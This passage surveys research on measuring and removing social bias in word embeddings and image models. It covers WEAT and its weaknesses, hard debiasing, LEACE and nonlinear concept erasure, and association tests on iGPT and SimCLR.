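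Each answer from a nearest-neighbour program can be traced to the five records behind it. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) tried to trace bias in GloVe to individual documents in a comparable way. They defined a document's contribution as the WEAT score of the original vectors minus the score after retraining without that document. Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so they estimated the change with influence functions, a statistical method for predicting how a fitted model would change if some of its data were removed. To simplify the calculation, they held the neighbour vectors and constants fixed so that they could work out each word's new vector separately.

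One of the two collections Brunet and colleagues studied was twenty years of New York Times articles. GloVe vectors trained on these articles linked science with male words and arts with female words, with an effect size of 1.14. To check their estimates of how removing articles would change this bias, they removed sets of articles and retrained the vectors. The predicted and actual scores agreed almost perfectly (*r*² of at least 0.985). Removing the 10,000 articles they estimated contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1 percent of the collection, also reduced word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11 without significantly harming its performance on analogies.

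Most of the 50 most influential articles made sense to a human reader. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men. An article on the pay and recognition of women in astronomy reduced it. Articles like these can affect the bias without containing a claim that women are bad at science, just as no record in the age classifier contains a claim about older people. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for "physics" near "he" would have missed them.

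*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended this kind of tracing to deep networks. Part of what Brunet and colleagues traced, however, was the sensitivity of the test, so the word2vec result does not show that removing 1 percent of the articles removed the stereotype. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A rare word's position depends on few occurrences, so a handful of articles can move it a long way and change the average. Removing just 0.07 percent of the articles reversed the sign of the GloVe score.

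### Whether the test measures what it seems to

Ethayarajh and colleagues found two further problems with WEAT, one of which concerns word frequency. The length of a word2vec vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. If "he" is more common than "she", a word with the same dot product with both will have a different cosine with each, and WEAT will register a bias. The problem is usually small for pairs like "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

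The other problem is that the formula divides by a standard deviation. In the example with four words, dividing every association by ten leaves the effect size at 1.94. A large effect size means that the two sets are well separated, but the association may be tiny. With one word in each set, the result is always 2 or −2. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to show that "door" scores as more male than "curtain" if the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", and as more female if they are "man" and "woman". Caliskan and colleagues used longer lists, which are harder to manipulate, but their effect sizes still do not measure how strong an association is. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed instead measuring how far a word's vector extends along the gender direction, a quantity that follows from the same log ratio.

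A WEAT score does not show that a program uses the association. Caliskan and colleagues imagine a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up the pleasantness of their words, and so would rate a sentence lower if an African American name replaced a European American one. Other programs might ignore the difference. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) states its finding in its title, and notes that researchers had gone from using WEAT as an indicator of bias to using it as a predictor without good grounds.

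By 2026 researchers had adapted WEAT to sentences, speech, images and video. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the original ten tests on seven models, including GloVe, word2vec and the early language model GPT-2. They were concerned that many models place their vectors in a narrow part of the space, where cosines are not very informative. Two randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 in GPT-2 and 0.192 in GloVe. They therefore rescaled each space so that its vectors spread out equally in all directions, and compared the results before and after.

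Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of race. On the longest list of names, GloVe's effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24, although it remained significant on two shorter lists. The association of male names with career and female names with family changed little, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. But word2vec's results for mathematics and science were no longer significant. In GPT-2, the association of science with men changed from −0.54 to 0.81, so an uncorrected test would have suggested the opposite of the stereotype.

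These numbers do not directly correct the 2017 numbers, because Ono and colleagues used a smaller version of GloVe. The rescaling is also better justified for GloVe than for word2vec. On a standard list of word pairs, it raised the correlation between GloVe's cosines and human similarity ratings from 0.477 to 0.586, but lowered word2vec's from 0.686 to 0.661. The lost results for word2vec may therefore be partly due to the rescaling itself.

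Researchers still apply WEAT to current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports testing two embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families on synthetic job postings. Postings in communal language, which stresses care and cooperation, lay closer to female words than did postings in agentic language, which stresses drive and independence. This matched how chat models had behaved in a recruitment experiment. But the chat models were separate from the embedding models, so the paper treats the result as indirect evidence, not as an explanation of the chat models' behavior.

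## Attempts to remove gender from word vectors

If gender varies along one direction in a space of word vectors, deleting that direction might remove the stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. In these vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" was close to the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

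Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing method starts from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten difference vectors, which are not quite parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender direction, *g*, as the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in these ten vectors.

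The second step, neutralising, removes this direction, *g*, from every word that is not gendered by definition. A word's vector *w* becomes *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, rescaled to a length of 1, while words like "queen" keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help pick out 218 gendered words, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the collection.

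Neutralising alone is not enough, as an invented example with three dimensions shows. The first coordinate is gender, "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "she" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and "nurse" is (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1). Setting the first coordinate of "nurse" to zero overshoots and leaves it closer to "he", because "he" and "she" also differ in the second coordinate. The third step, equalising, replaces the second coordinates of "he" and "she" with their average, 0.7. It then sets their gender coordinates to 0.71 and −0.71, which restores the length of 1. The cosines change as follows:

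| | "nurse" and "he" | "nurse" and "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| After neutralising | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| After equalising | 0.69 | 0.69 |

To test the method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 word pairs that differed in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten people to judge each pair. The share of pairs that at least half the judges called stereotyped fell from 19 percent to 6 percent after debiasing. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by no more than 0.4 points.

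Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to one another. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball-football scale, although "bookkeeper" still was. They had no independent measure of this indirect bias, so they could not tell how much remained.

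### What remains without the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that hard debiasing mostly hides the bias. It changes where neutral words lie in relation to "he" and "she", but most neutral words stay about as close to one another as before. To see why, add "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.7, 0.3) and "engineer" at (0.5, −0.6, 0.4) to the invented example, and set every first coordinate to zero:

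| Cosine | With the gender coordinate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse" and "receptionist" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "nurse" and "engineer" | −0.83 | −0.76 |

After debiasing, "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". The second coordinate is positive for "nurse" and "receptionist", which are stereotyped as female, and negative for "engineer", so a program could use it to guess the number that debiasing deleted.

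Gonen and Goldberg looked for the same effect in real vectors. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into the last coordinate so that users can drop it. First, they sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words, according to the original vectors, into two clusters by distance alone. Then they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict the original gender lean of 4,000 others. Finally, they compared each profession's original lean with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours. Guessing would score about 50 percent on the first two tests.

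| Test | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Original GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The deleted information is clearly recoverable, but it is less clear how much of it is prejudice. The most gendered words included "breastfeeding" and "burly", which have more to do with sex than "nurse" does. Two words can also be similar for reasons other than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but would be related anyway.

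Gonen and Goldberg were concerned about programs that learn to screen résumés from biased past decisions. Such a program could learn to favour words from the male cluster without using the gender direction. This is an instance of Johnson's proxy problem, because the remaining coordinates act as proxies for the deleted one.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used a program to find the directions to delete. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict whether a word leans male or female. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the word's vector by a weight and adds up the results. The method then deletes the direction given by those weights, so that the probe's total is the same for every word. It repeats these steps as long as a new probe trained on the edited vectors can still predict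 which way words lean.

After 35 rounds of deleting directions from GloVe vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. The choice of directions mattered as well as their number. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, whereas deleting ten hand-picked differences such as "she" minus "he" left it at 80.7 percent. But a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries, still predicted gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original lean and the gender lean of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

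Later work suggests that Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions partly reflects how their method searches. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of that method did, and disturbed the rest of the space less. The projection deletes the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. In the invented example, subtracting "engineer" from the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" gives (−0.95, 1.35, −0.2). This direction depends more on the second coordinate than on the one labelled gender, so deleting it does not have the same effect as deleting "he" minus "she".

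*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, explains why one direction can be enough. Let *X* be the vectors and *Z* an attribute with the values 0 and 1. The central theorem is that no linear probe predicts *Z* from *X* better than a constant guess exactly when every coordinate of *X* has zero covariance with *Z*. For a two-valued attribute,

Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average of *X*ᵢ where *Z* = 1 − average of *X*ᵢ where *Z* = 0)

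where *p* is the share of cases with *Z* = 1. The covariances are therefore all zero when the two groups have the same average vector.

"Better" here means a lower loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training minimises. The theorem covers convex losses, for which replacing a group's predictions with their average never increases the group's average loss. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. If both groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average output, and replacing every output with that constant doesn't increase the loss. No linear probe can therefore beat the best constant. If the average vectors differ in some coordinate, a probe with a small weight on that coordinate can achieve a lower standard loss than any constant.

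The theorem leads to a formula for the edit, which involves no repeated training. For a two-valued attribute, and if no coordinate is redundant, it simplifies to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*]

Here *δ* is the difference between the two group averages, *μ* is the overall average, and Σ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates. The fraction is a single number, so the edit moves each vector some distance along *δ*. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit that meets the condition changes the vectors less, measured by average squared distance. Four invented people with two coordinates each show what it does:

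| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Second woman | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| First man | (0, −3) | (−1, −1) |
| Second man | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |

The averages were (−1, 2) for women and (1, −2) for men, and both are now (0, 0). Calculating *δ* requires knowing people's sex, but one can then apply the formula to someone whose sex is unknown.

The edited women and men are identical here, but usually only the averages match. Suppose a single coordinate is −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A nonlinear probe that squares the number gets 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, so it makes no mistakes. Even a hand-picked cut-off at 1.5 classifies three of the four values correctly, which is possible because the theorem limits loss, not accuracy.

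### Why gender survives within a profession

Both methods have also been useful beyond word lists. Ravfogel, Belrose and their colleagues tested them on almost 400,000 online biographies. BERT, a language model from 2018, turned each biography into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict which of 28 professions the person had. The gender gap is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly.

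| Edit | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

Most of LEACE's benefit disappeared when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, even though linear probes could not detect gender in those vectors. This can happen because LEACE equalises the average vectors for women and men overall, but not within a profession such as nursing.

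Equalising the overall averages for women and men can create a difference between women and men in the same profession. Suppose 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men in a collection are nurses, and a linear score is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The average score is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. LEACE makes these averages equal. If the score still places nurses one point above other people of the same sex, women must on average score 0.6 points lower than men with the same job.

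He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the attribute correlates with the task, no edit can equalise the groups both overall and within each class without destroying the linear information about the task. They also applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models produced for photographs of faces. Across 85 pairs of attributes (a pair might combine hair colour with smiling), the erased attribute remained detectable within classes for all four models.

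*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE so that the vectors keep their covariance with the task. The method still equalises the overall averages, so this conflict remains. He and colleagues instead equalise the groups within each class and accept an overall difference. Someone could then still guess from the edited vectors that a nurse is probably a woman, but only because of her job. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea on the biographies, training each round's probe on people from a single profession.

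### Erasure that nonlinear probes cannot undo

Hiding gender from every possible probe is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody can do it without damaging the vectors unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain an attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the task as "largely an open problem". *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a function that guarantees perfect erasure, but it requires knowing the full distribution of the vectors, which may be hard to estimate from limited data.

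*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that trains a series of small networks to reduce the dependence between vectors and gender while keeping other information. Its measure of dependence also detects nonlinear relationships and is zero only if two quantities are independent. In the paper's main comparisons, nonlinear probes could still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points on vectors treated with the best earlier method. Obliviator brought the probes close to chance but made the vectors less useful for predicting professions.

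Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) lessened this drawback in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their program has an encoder, which compresses a vector into a new one, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the original from the new vector and the person's gender. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and any dependence between the new vector and gender. Because the decoder is given gender separately, the new vector only needs to keep the other information.

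With BERT vectors of the biographies, both methods reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56 percent, close to chance. Profession accuracy was then about 74 percent with the new method and 56 percent with Obliviator, or 61 percent if Obliviator could use profession labels during erasure. The classifiers in the table above reached 79 to 81 percent on unedited BERT vectors, although their set-up was not identical.

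Simai and colleagues also proved that their method removes gender and nothing else if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the new vectors are fully independent of gender. Training may not meet either condition. For the proof, they also assume that everything else in a biography is independent of gender, which is untrue of professions. They acknowledge that without this independence, it is impossible to both erase gender perfectly and preserve everything else perfectly. In their simulations, small departures from independence did only a little harm.

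Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender reduced accuracy less when the vectors came from more capable language models. With DeepSeek's vectors and profession labels, accuracy at predicting profession fell only mildly. They take this as strong evidence that the size of the loss depends on how a model has mixed gender with profession, and not necessarily on how the two are related in the world. This cannot be the whole explanation, because if most nurses are women, a vector that identifies someone as a nurse also gives a clue to that person's gender, however well the model separates the two.

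Removing an attribute can also damage other information in the vectors, and developers usually don't know everything the vectors encode, so they can't list everything an edit should preserve. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that vectors from real text occupy only a small, structured part of the space. Their method finds the change that would most reduce how well a nonlinear probe can predict the attribute, but keeps only the part that follows the directions in which nearby real vectors vary. They tested it in 119 settings with text and images, and report that it removed more of the attribute than Obliviator for the same permitted damage to other information.

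### Whether less biased vectors make fairer applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether a lower bias score for word vectors predicts a fairer application. They trained word2vec and fastText on English and Spanish text and made more and less biased versions of the vectors. For some versions, they removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text. For others, they moved the vectors for pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart after training. They then used each version in a program that detects hate speech or one that works out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution).

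Across hundreds of trained models, the WEAT score correlated moderately strongly with the application's bias in a few conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing. They expected it to change WEAT scores without changing applications, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves words among the same neighbours.

Bias in word vectors may fail to correlate with bias in applications partly because the tests measure different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference program's accuracy score differed by about 0.1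 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the choice of dataset also mattered for language models. A measure of bias in their representations correlated strongly with application bias when both were measured on the same dataset, but the correlation fell to *r*² = 0.025 when the representations were measured on a different one.

Language models add a further complication, because developers often continue training them on the final task, a step called fine-tuning. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five fine-tuned models on the biographies and found that some measures of bias in the representations correlated strongly with the gender gap, and others less so. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bias carries over from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. By contrast,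 *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases can carry over when users give a pretrained model instructions without fine-tuning it. The results for fine-tuning may therefore not apply to chatbots.

Editing representations can still help. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in a language model before fine-tuning it on four tasks, including hate speech detection and occupation prediction, and describes the approach as effective. On the biographies, nullspace projection also did better than deleting names and pronouns. With fastText vectors, the correlation between a profession's gender gap and its share of women was 0.43 after nullspace projection, compared with 0.71 in an earlier study that deleted those words.

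These successes are compatible with the weak correlations because the researchers measured bias in the application rather than inferring it from a score for the vectors. Such a score can miss a change in the application's bias. Refitting the LEACE classifier almost doubled its gender gap, but a linear probe on the vectors would have predicted gender no better than chance both before and after.

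## Image models trained without labels

Word vectors are trained on text, which names social groups with words like "she" and "woman", but photographs alone contain no such names. If a network trained only on photographs links men with careers, it has learned the link without being given labels for either. Such networks therefore offer a more direct test of Johnson's suggestion that programs can acquire stereotypes without labels for the groups concerned.

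### Predicting the next pixel

iGPT, from 2020, has almost the same design as the language model GPT-2, but it predicts pixels instead of words. The version tested for stereotypes shrinks each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels and lays the rows end to end, which makes a sequence of 1,024 pixels. At each position, it calculates how probable each colour is, given all the earlier pixels. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the colour that actually came next.

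A network that distinguishes men from women can better predict what appears below a face. Suppose half the portraits in a collection show men, and a dark jacket appears below 60 percent of the men's faces and 20 percent of the women's. A model that treats all faces alike does best by predicting a jacket with a probability of 40 percent. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, is 0.67. A model that predicts 60 percent for men and 20 percent for women has an average loss of 0.59. Training will therefore tend to make the network represent men's and women's faces differently, although the difference could depend on hair length or make-up.

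OpenAI's *Image GPT* similarly suggests that a model that can draw recognisable objects probably also has information about what kinds of objects they are. *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* reports that a linear probe on Image GPT's representations reached 96.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

### Matching two views of one photograph

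*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a program that uses a different approach, called contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two altered versions, or views, of every photograph in a batch. To make each view, it selects a random part of the photograph, enlarges it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. One view of a portrait might show the face and the other a shirt collar. An encoder network turns each view into a list of numbers, and a small additional network turns that list into a shorter one, *z*. Developers discard the additional network after training.

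Training adjusts both networks so that each view's *z* is closer to its partner's than to those of views from other photographs. For a view *i* and its partner *j*, the loss is

ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −log [e^(sim(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)/τ) / Σₖ e^(sim(*zᵢ*, *zₖ*)/τ)]

where sim is the cosine similarity and the sum covers every view in the batch except *i*. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how much differences in similarity matter. Here is an invented batch of two photographs, with τ set to 0.1:

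| | Cosine with partner | Cosine with the other photograph's two views | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.128 |
| Partner moves closer | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.049 |
| Similar view moves away | 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.008 |

Real batches are much larger. With 8,192 photographs, each view has one partner to approach and 16,382 other views to move away from.

### Why people in similar clothes become neighbours

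The loss pushes apart any two photographs, even if both show men in suits. But it also pulls together things that tend to appear in the same photograph. If the network could fit every pair of views independently, the loss would be lowest when the similarity of two views divided by the temperature (sim/τ) equalled their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Word2vec approximates the same quantity for words.

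Suppose that 500 of 1,000 portraits show men, and that 90 of the 100 people wearing ties are men. A view of a tie is then paired with a man's face 1.8 times as often as chance would predict, and with a woman's face 0.2 times as often. The natural logarithm of 1.8 divided by 0.2 is about 2.2. With τ at 0.1, the tie's cosine with men's faces would be 0.22 higher than with women's, if views contained no information beyond which of these things they showed. The faces of two men who never appeared in the same photograph can end up close together because both lie near ties.

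*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) attributes such groupings to different images having views that look almost identical. Close-ups of tyres from two different cars may look so similar that the network gives them nearly the same numbers. The network must also place each close-up near other views of the same car, so the two cars end up close together. Similar jackets could link two men in the same way, and similar kitchens could link two women.

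How much this happens depends on how strongly the program alters the photographs. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), which presents an earlier version of the theory, reports an experiment in which very weak alterations linked few images and gave 25 percent accuracy. Stronger ones gave 75 percent, but the strongest mostly linked images of different classes and gave 29 percent. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites an objection that such overlaps are rare in practice, so they may not be why the method works. The calculation with ties does not need identical views, but it is an idealisation. Brunet and colleagues traced word associations to newspaper articles, but none of these researchers traced an association between men and suits to particular photographs.

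### An association test for pictures

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tested iGPT and SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. Both had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web photographs with object labels, without using the labels. The Image Embedding Association Test uses the same formula as the test for word vectors, with pictures in place of words. To represent "male", for example, Steed and Caliskan searched Google Images for words such as "man" and "uncle". They chose pictures of people against plain backgrounds so that background details such as an office could not cause the result, although clothing such as a suit still could.

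They repeated 15 tests that psychologists had used on people. The table shows nine of them, with an asterisk where the probability of so large an effect by chance was below 5 percent:

| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
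| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Young people pleasant, old people unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

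On eight tests, at least one model showed the same bias as humans: the first seven in the table and a second weapons test with more modern objects. The other seven tests, on age, race, disability, religion, sexuality, Asian Americans and Native Americans, showed no significant bias. Ten of the 30 results were significant at the 5 percent level; chance alone would produce one or two.

Steed and Caliskan think the seven tests probably failed because they used fewer than ten pictures per group. But five of the eight successful tests used only six to ten, and with so few pictures, the choice of pictures can strongly affect the result. When they compared 40 new pictures of White people with 40 of Black people, iGPT associated White people with pleasantness, with an effect size of 1.16. When they divided the same 80 pictures by sex instead, the effect size for iGPT's association of men with science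 was zero, down from 0.44 in the original test, and the effect size for its association of men with careers was 0.81, up from 0.62.

### Completing a portrait

Steed and Caliskan also tested what iGPT draws. They took five male and five female faces generated by another program, cropped them below the neck, and had iGPT complete each one eight times, producing 40 pictures for each sex. Of the women's pictures, 52.5 percent (21) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the men's, 7.5 percent (3) showed a bare chest or a low-cut top and 42.5 percent (17) showed a suit or other career clothing.

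The sample is small, and eight completions of the same face are not independent, so the percentages are rough. But the difference is large, and the portraits differed only in what remained above the crop. iGPT must therefore have picked up something from the faces that correlates with sex. This could be a general category for sex or a looser collection of cues such as hair and make-up. Training a probe for sex or changing something inside the model might have helped to tell these apart, but Steed and Caliskan did neither.

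Association tests on iGPT's last layer alone, which produces the pixel predictions, would have missed this bias. Only two of the 15 tests were significant there, even at the 10 percent level, and flowers were no longer more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were. The iGPT results in the table of association tests come from the 20th of 48 layers, where the representations are better for recognising objects.

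### Differences between training methods and layers

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared eleven ways of training without labels. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet, though some for longer than others. The eleven included contrastive methods, methods that sort images into clusters, and methods that solve a geometric puzzle, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated.

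Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 association tests on the last layer of each model and counted a result as a bias if its *p*-value was below 0.01. The contrastive models each had between 8 and 12 biases, a clustering model called ODC had two, and the rotation model had none. They suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance similarities between images more than a geometric task such as predicting rotation does. A network can often tell which way up a portrait is without encoding what the person is wearing.

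Two contrastive methods that use no labels, BYOL and MoCo, produced more biases than ordinary training with ImageNet's labels, although their models were less accurate. In general, accuracy was not a good guide to how many biases a model had. One of the least accurate models, which predicts where one patch of a photograph lies relative to another, was among those with the most biases.

In the contrastive models, biases generally became stronger and more numerous towards the last layers of the network. Sirotkin and colleagues therefore recommend considering bias when choosing which layer to use. In one contrastive model, the total strength of the biases differed by 9 percent between two late layers, while accuracy differed by only 0.01 percentage points.

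The first layer had strong biases in every model, which pointed to a problem with the test itself. Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, also appeared to have many biases. Sirotkin and colleagues took 13 of these biases and shuffled the pixels in the pictures of the two groups being compared, which removes everything recognisable but keeps the brightness and colours. Eleven of the 13 remained. Pictures chosen to represent pleasantness have more bright pixels, as do pictures of people with light skin.

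Steed and Caliskan had no untrained network for comparison, so differences in brightness between the pictures might explain some of their results, especially the one for skin tone. They checked for false positives by regrouping pictures at random, but this check cannot reveal a real difference in brightness between the original groups. Brightness alone is less likely to explain the differences between training methods, because every model received the same test pictures. It also cannot easily explain why iGPT drew bikinis below women's faces and suits below men's.

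### Whether unlabelled data are free of human supervision

Image models trained without labels still learn from photographs that people took and selected. The conference paper *Position* (Lao, 2026) argues that this is a form of human supervision. A photographer centres an object that seems worth showing, and someone else selects the picture for a dataset. An image search for "cup" mostly returns cups with their handles pointing the same way. People also choose how a program alters the photographs, and so which differences the network learns to ignore. For example, flipping a photograph is harmless when it shows a dog but can change the meaning of a road sign.

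ImageNet's labels influenced iGPT even though it was trained without them. ImageNet's creators used search engines to find photographs for a list of categories, including "groom". In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) consider the search engines and the choice of categories the main sources of bias in ImageNet. If a search for "groom" returned mostly photographs of White men, most of the grooms in iGPT's training images would be White.

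Lao agrees that every learning system depends on human choices and that these choices are often useful, but thinks this is all the more reason to state them. One could instead argue that this dependence makes the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning largely a matter of words. Lao also accepts that some of what networks learn without labels comes from geometry or motion, not from human preferences. The paper is about assumptions in general and does not discuss stereotypes.

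The argument does not refute Johnson, whose library example already involves a sample distorted by how someone collected it. Nobody gave iGPT or SimCLR labels for sex or race during training, but the absence of labels is weak evidence that a network has no categories. If people photograph men and women differently, a network can often predict the photographs better by distinguishing men from women, as in the example with jackets.

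### A dataset without people

Leaving people out of the training photographs should prevent a network from learning how people typically appear. Asano and colleagues built PASS, a dataset without people, for this kind of training. They started with 100 million photographs from the website Flickr, kept those with a suitable licence, and used detection programs to remove pictures with people. They then took at most 80 pictures from any one photographer and paid annotators to check those for people, body parts and personal information. PASS contains about 1.4 million unlabelled photographs, which were not selected by a search engine.

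Networks trained on PASS did about as well as those trained on ImageNet when applied to other datasets, even on tasks that involve people. The following scores are for MoCo-v2, a contrastive method:

| Task | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising places | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| Recognising flowers | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| Recognising CIFAR-10 objects | 91.6 | 81.0 |
| Detecting people | 55.5 | 55.5 |
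| Estimating body poses | 65.0 | 64.9 |

Asano and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lower score on CIFAR-10 is that ImageNet contains all of CIFAR-10's categories. Removing people from ImageNet also made little difference to most results. So for many purposes, developers do not need photographs of people in the first stage of training.

These experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show that PASS reduces stereotyped bias. Asano and colleagues warn that the dataset is "by no means bias-free". Most of the photographs with a recorded location come from places such as the United States, Europe and Japan, and pictures of poorer countries may show what tourists found typical. The network must also learn from photographs of people before it can detect them or estimate their poses, and it could acquire stereotypes at that stage. An association test would need an untrained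 network for comparison, because even random weights can appear biased.

### Models that learn from captions

Many current image models also learn from text. CLIP uses contrastive learning to match each photograph with its caption instead of with another view of the same photograph. The captions usually come from web pages, so nobody has to label the photographs for training. But the captions contain words like "woman" and "nurse", which makes these models a less direct test of learning without category labels. They are still widely used, and Lao found that recent computer vision papers with "unsupervised" in the title increasingly rely on a few pretrained models, notably CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone. Any stereotypes in these models could therefore affect many other systems.

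*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely such models follow their data. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the apparent sex and race of people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Men appeared with crime-related words 57 percent more often than their share of the images would predict. The figure was 51 percent for people who looked Black and 206 percent for those who looked Middle Eastern.

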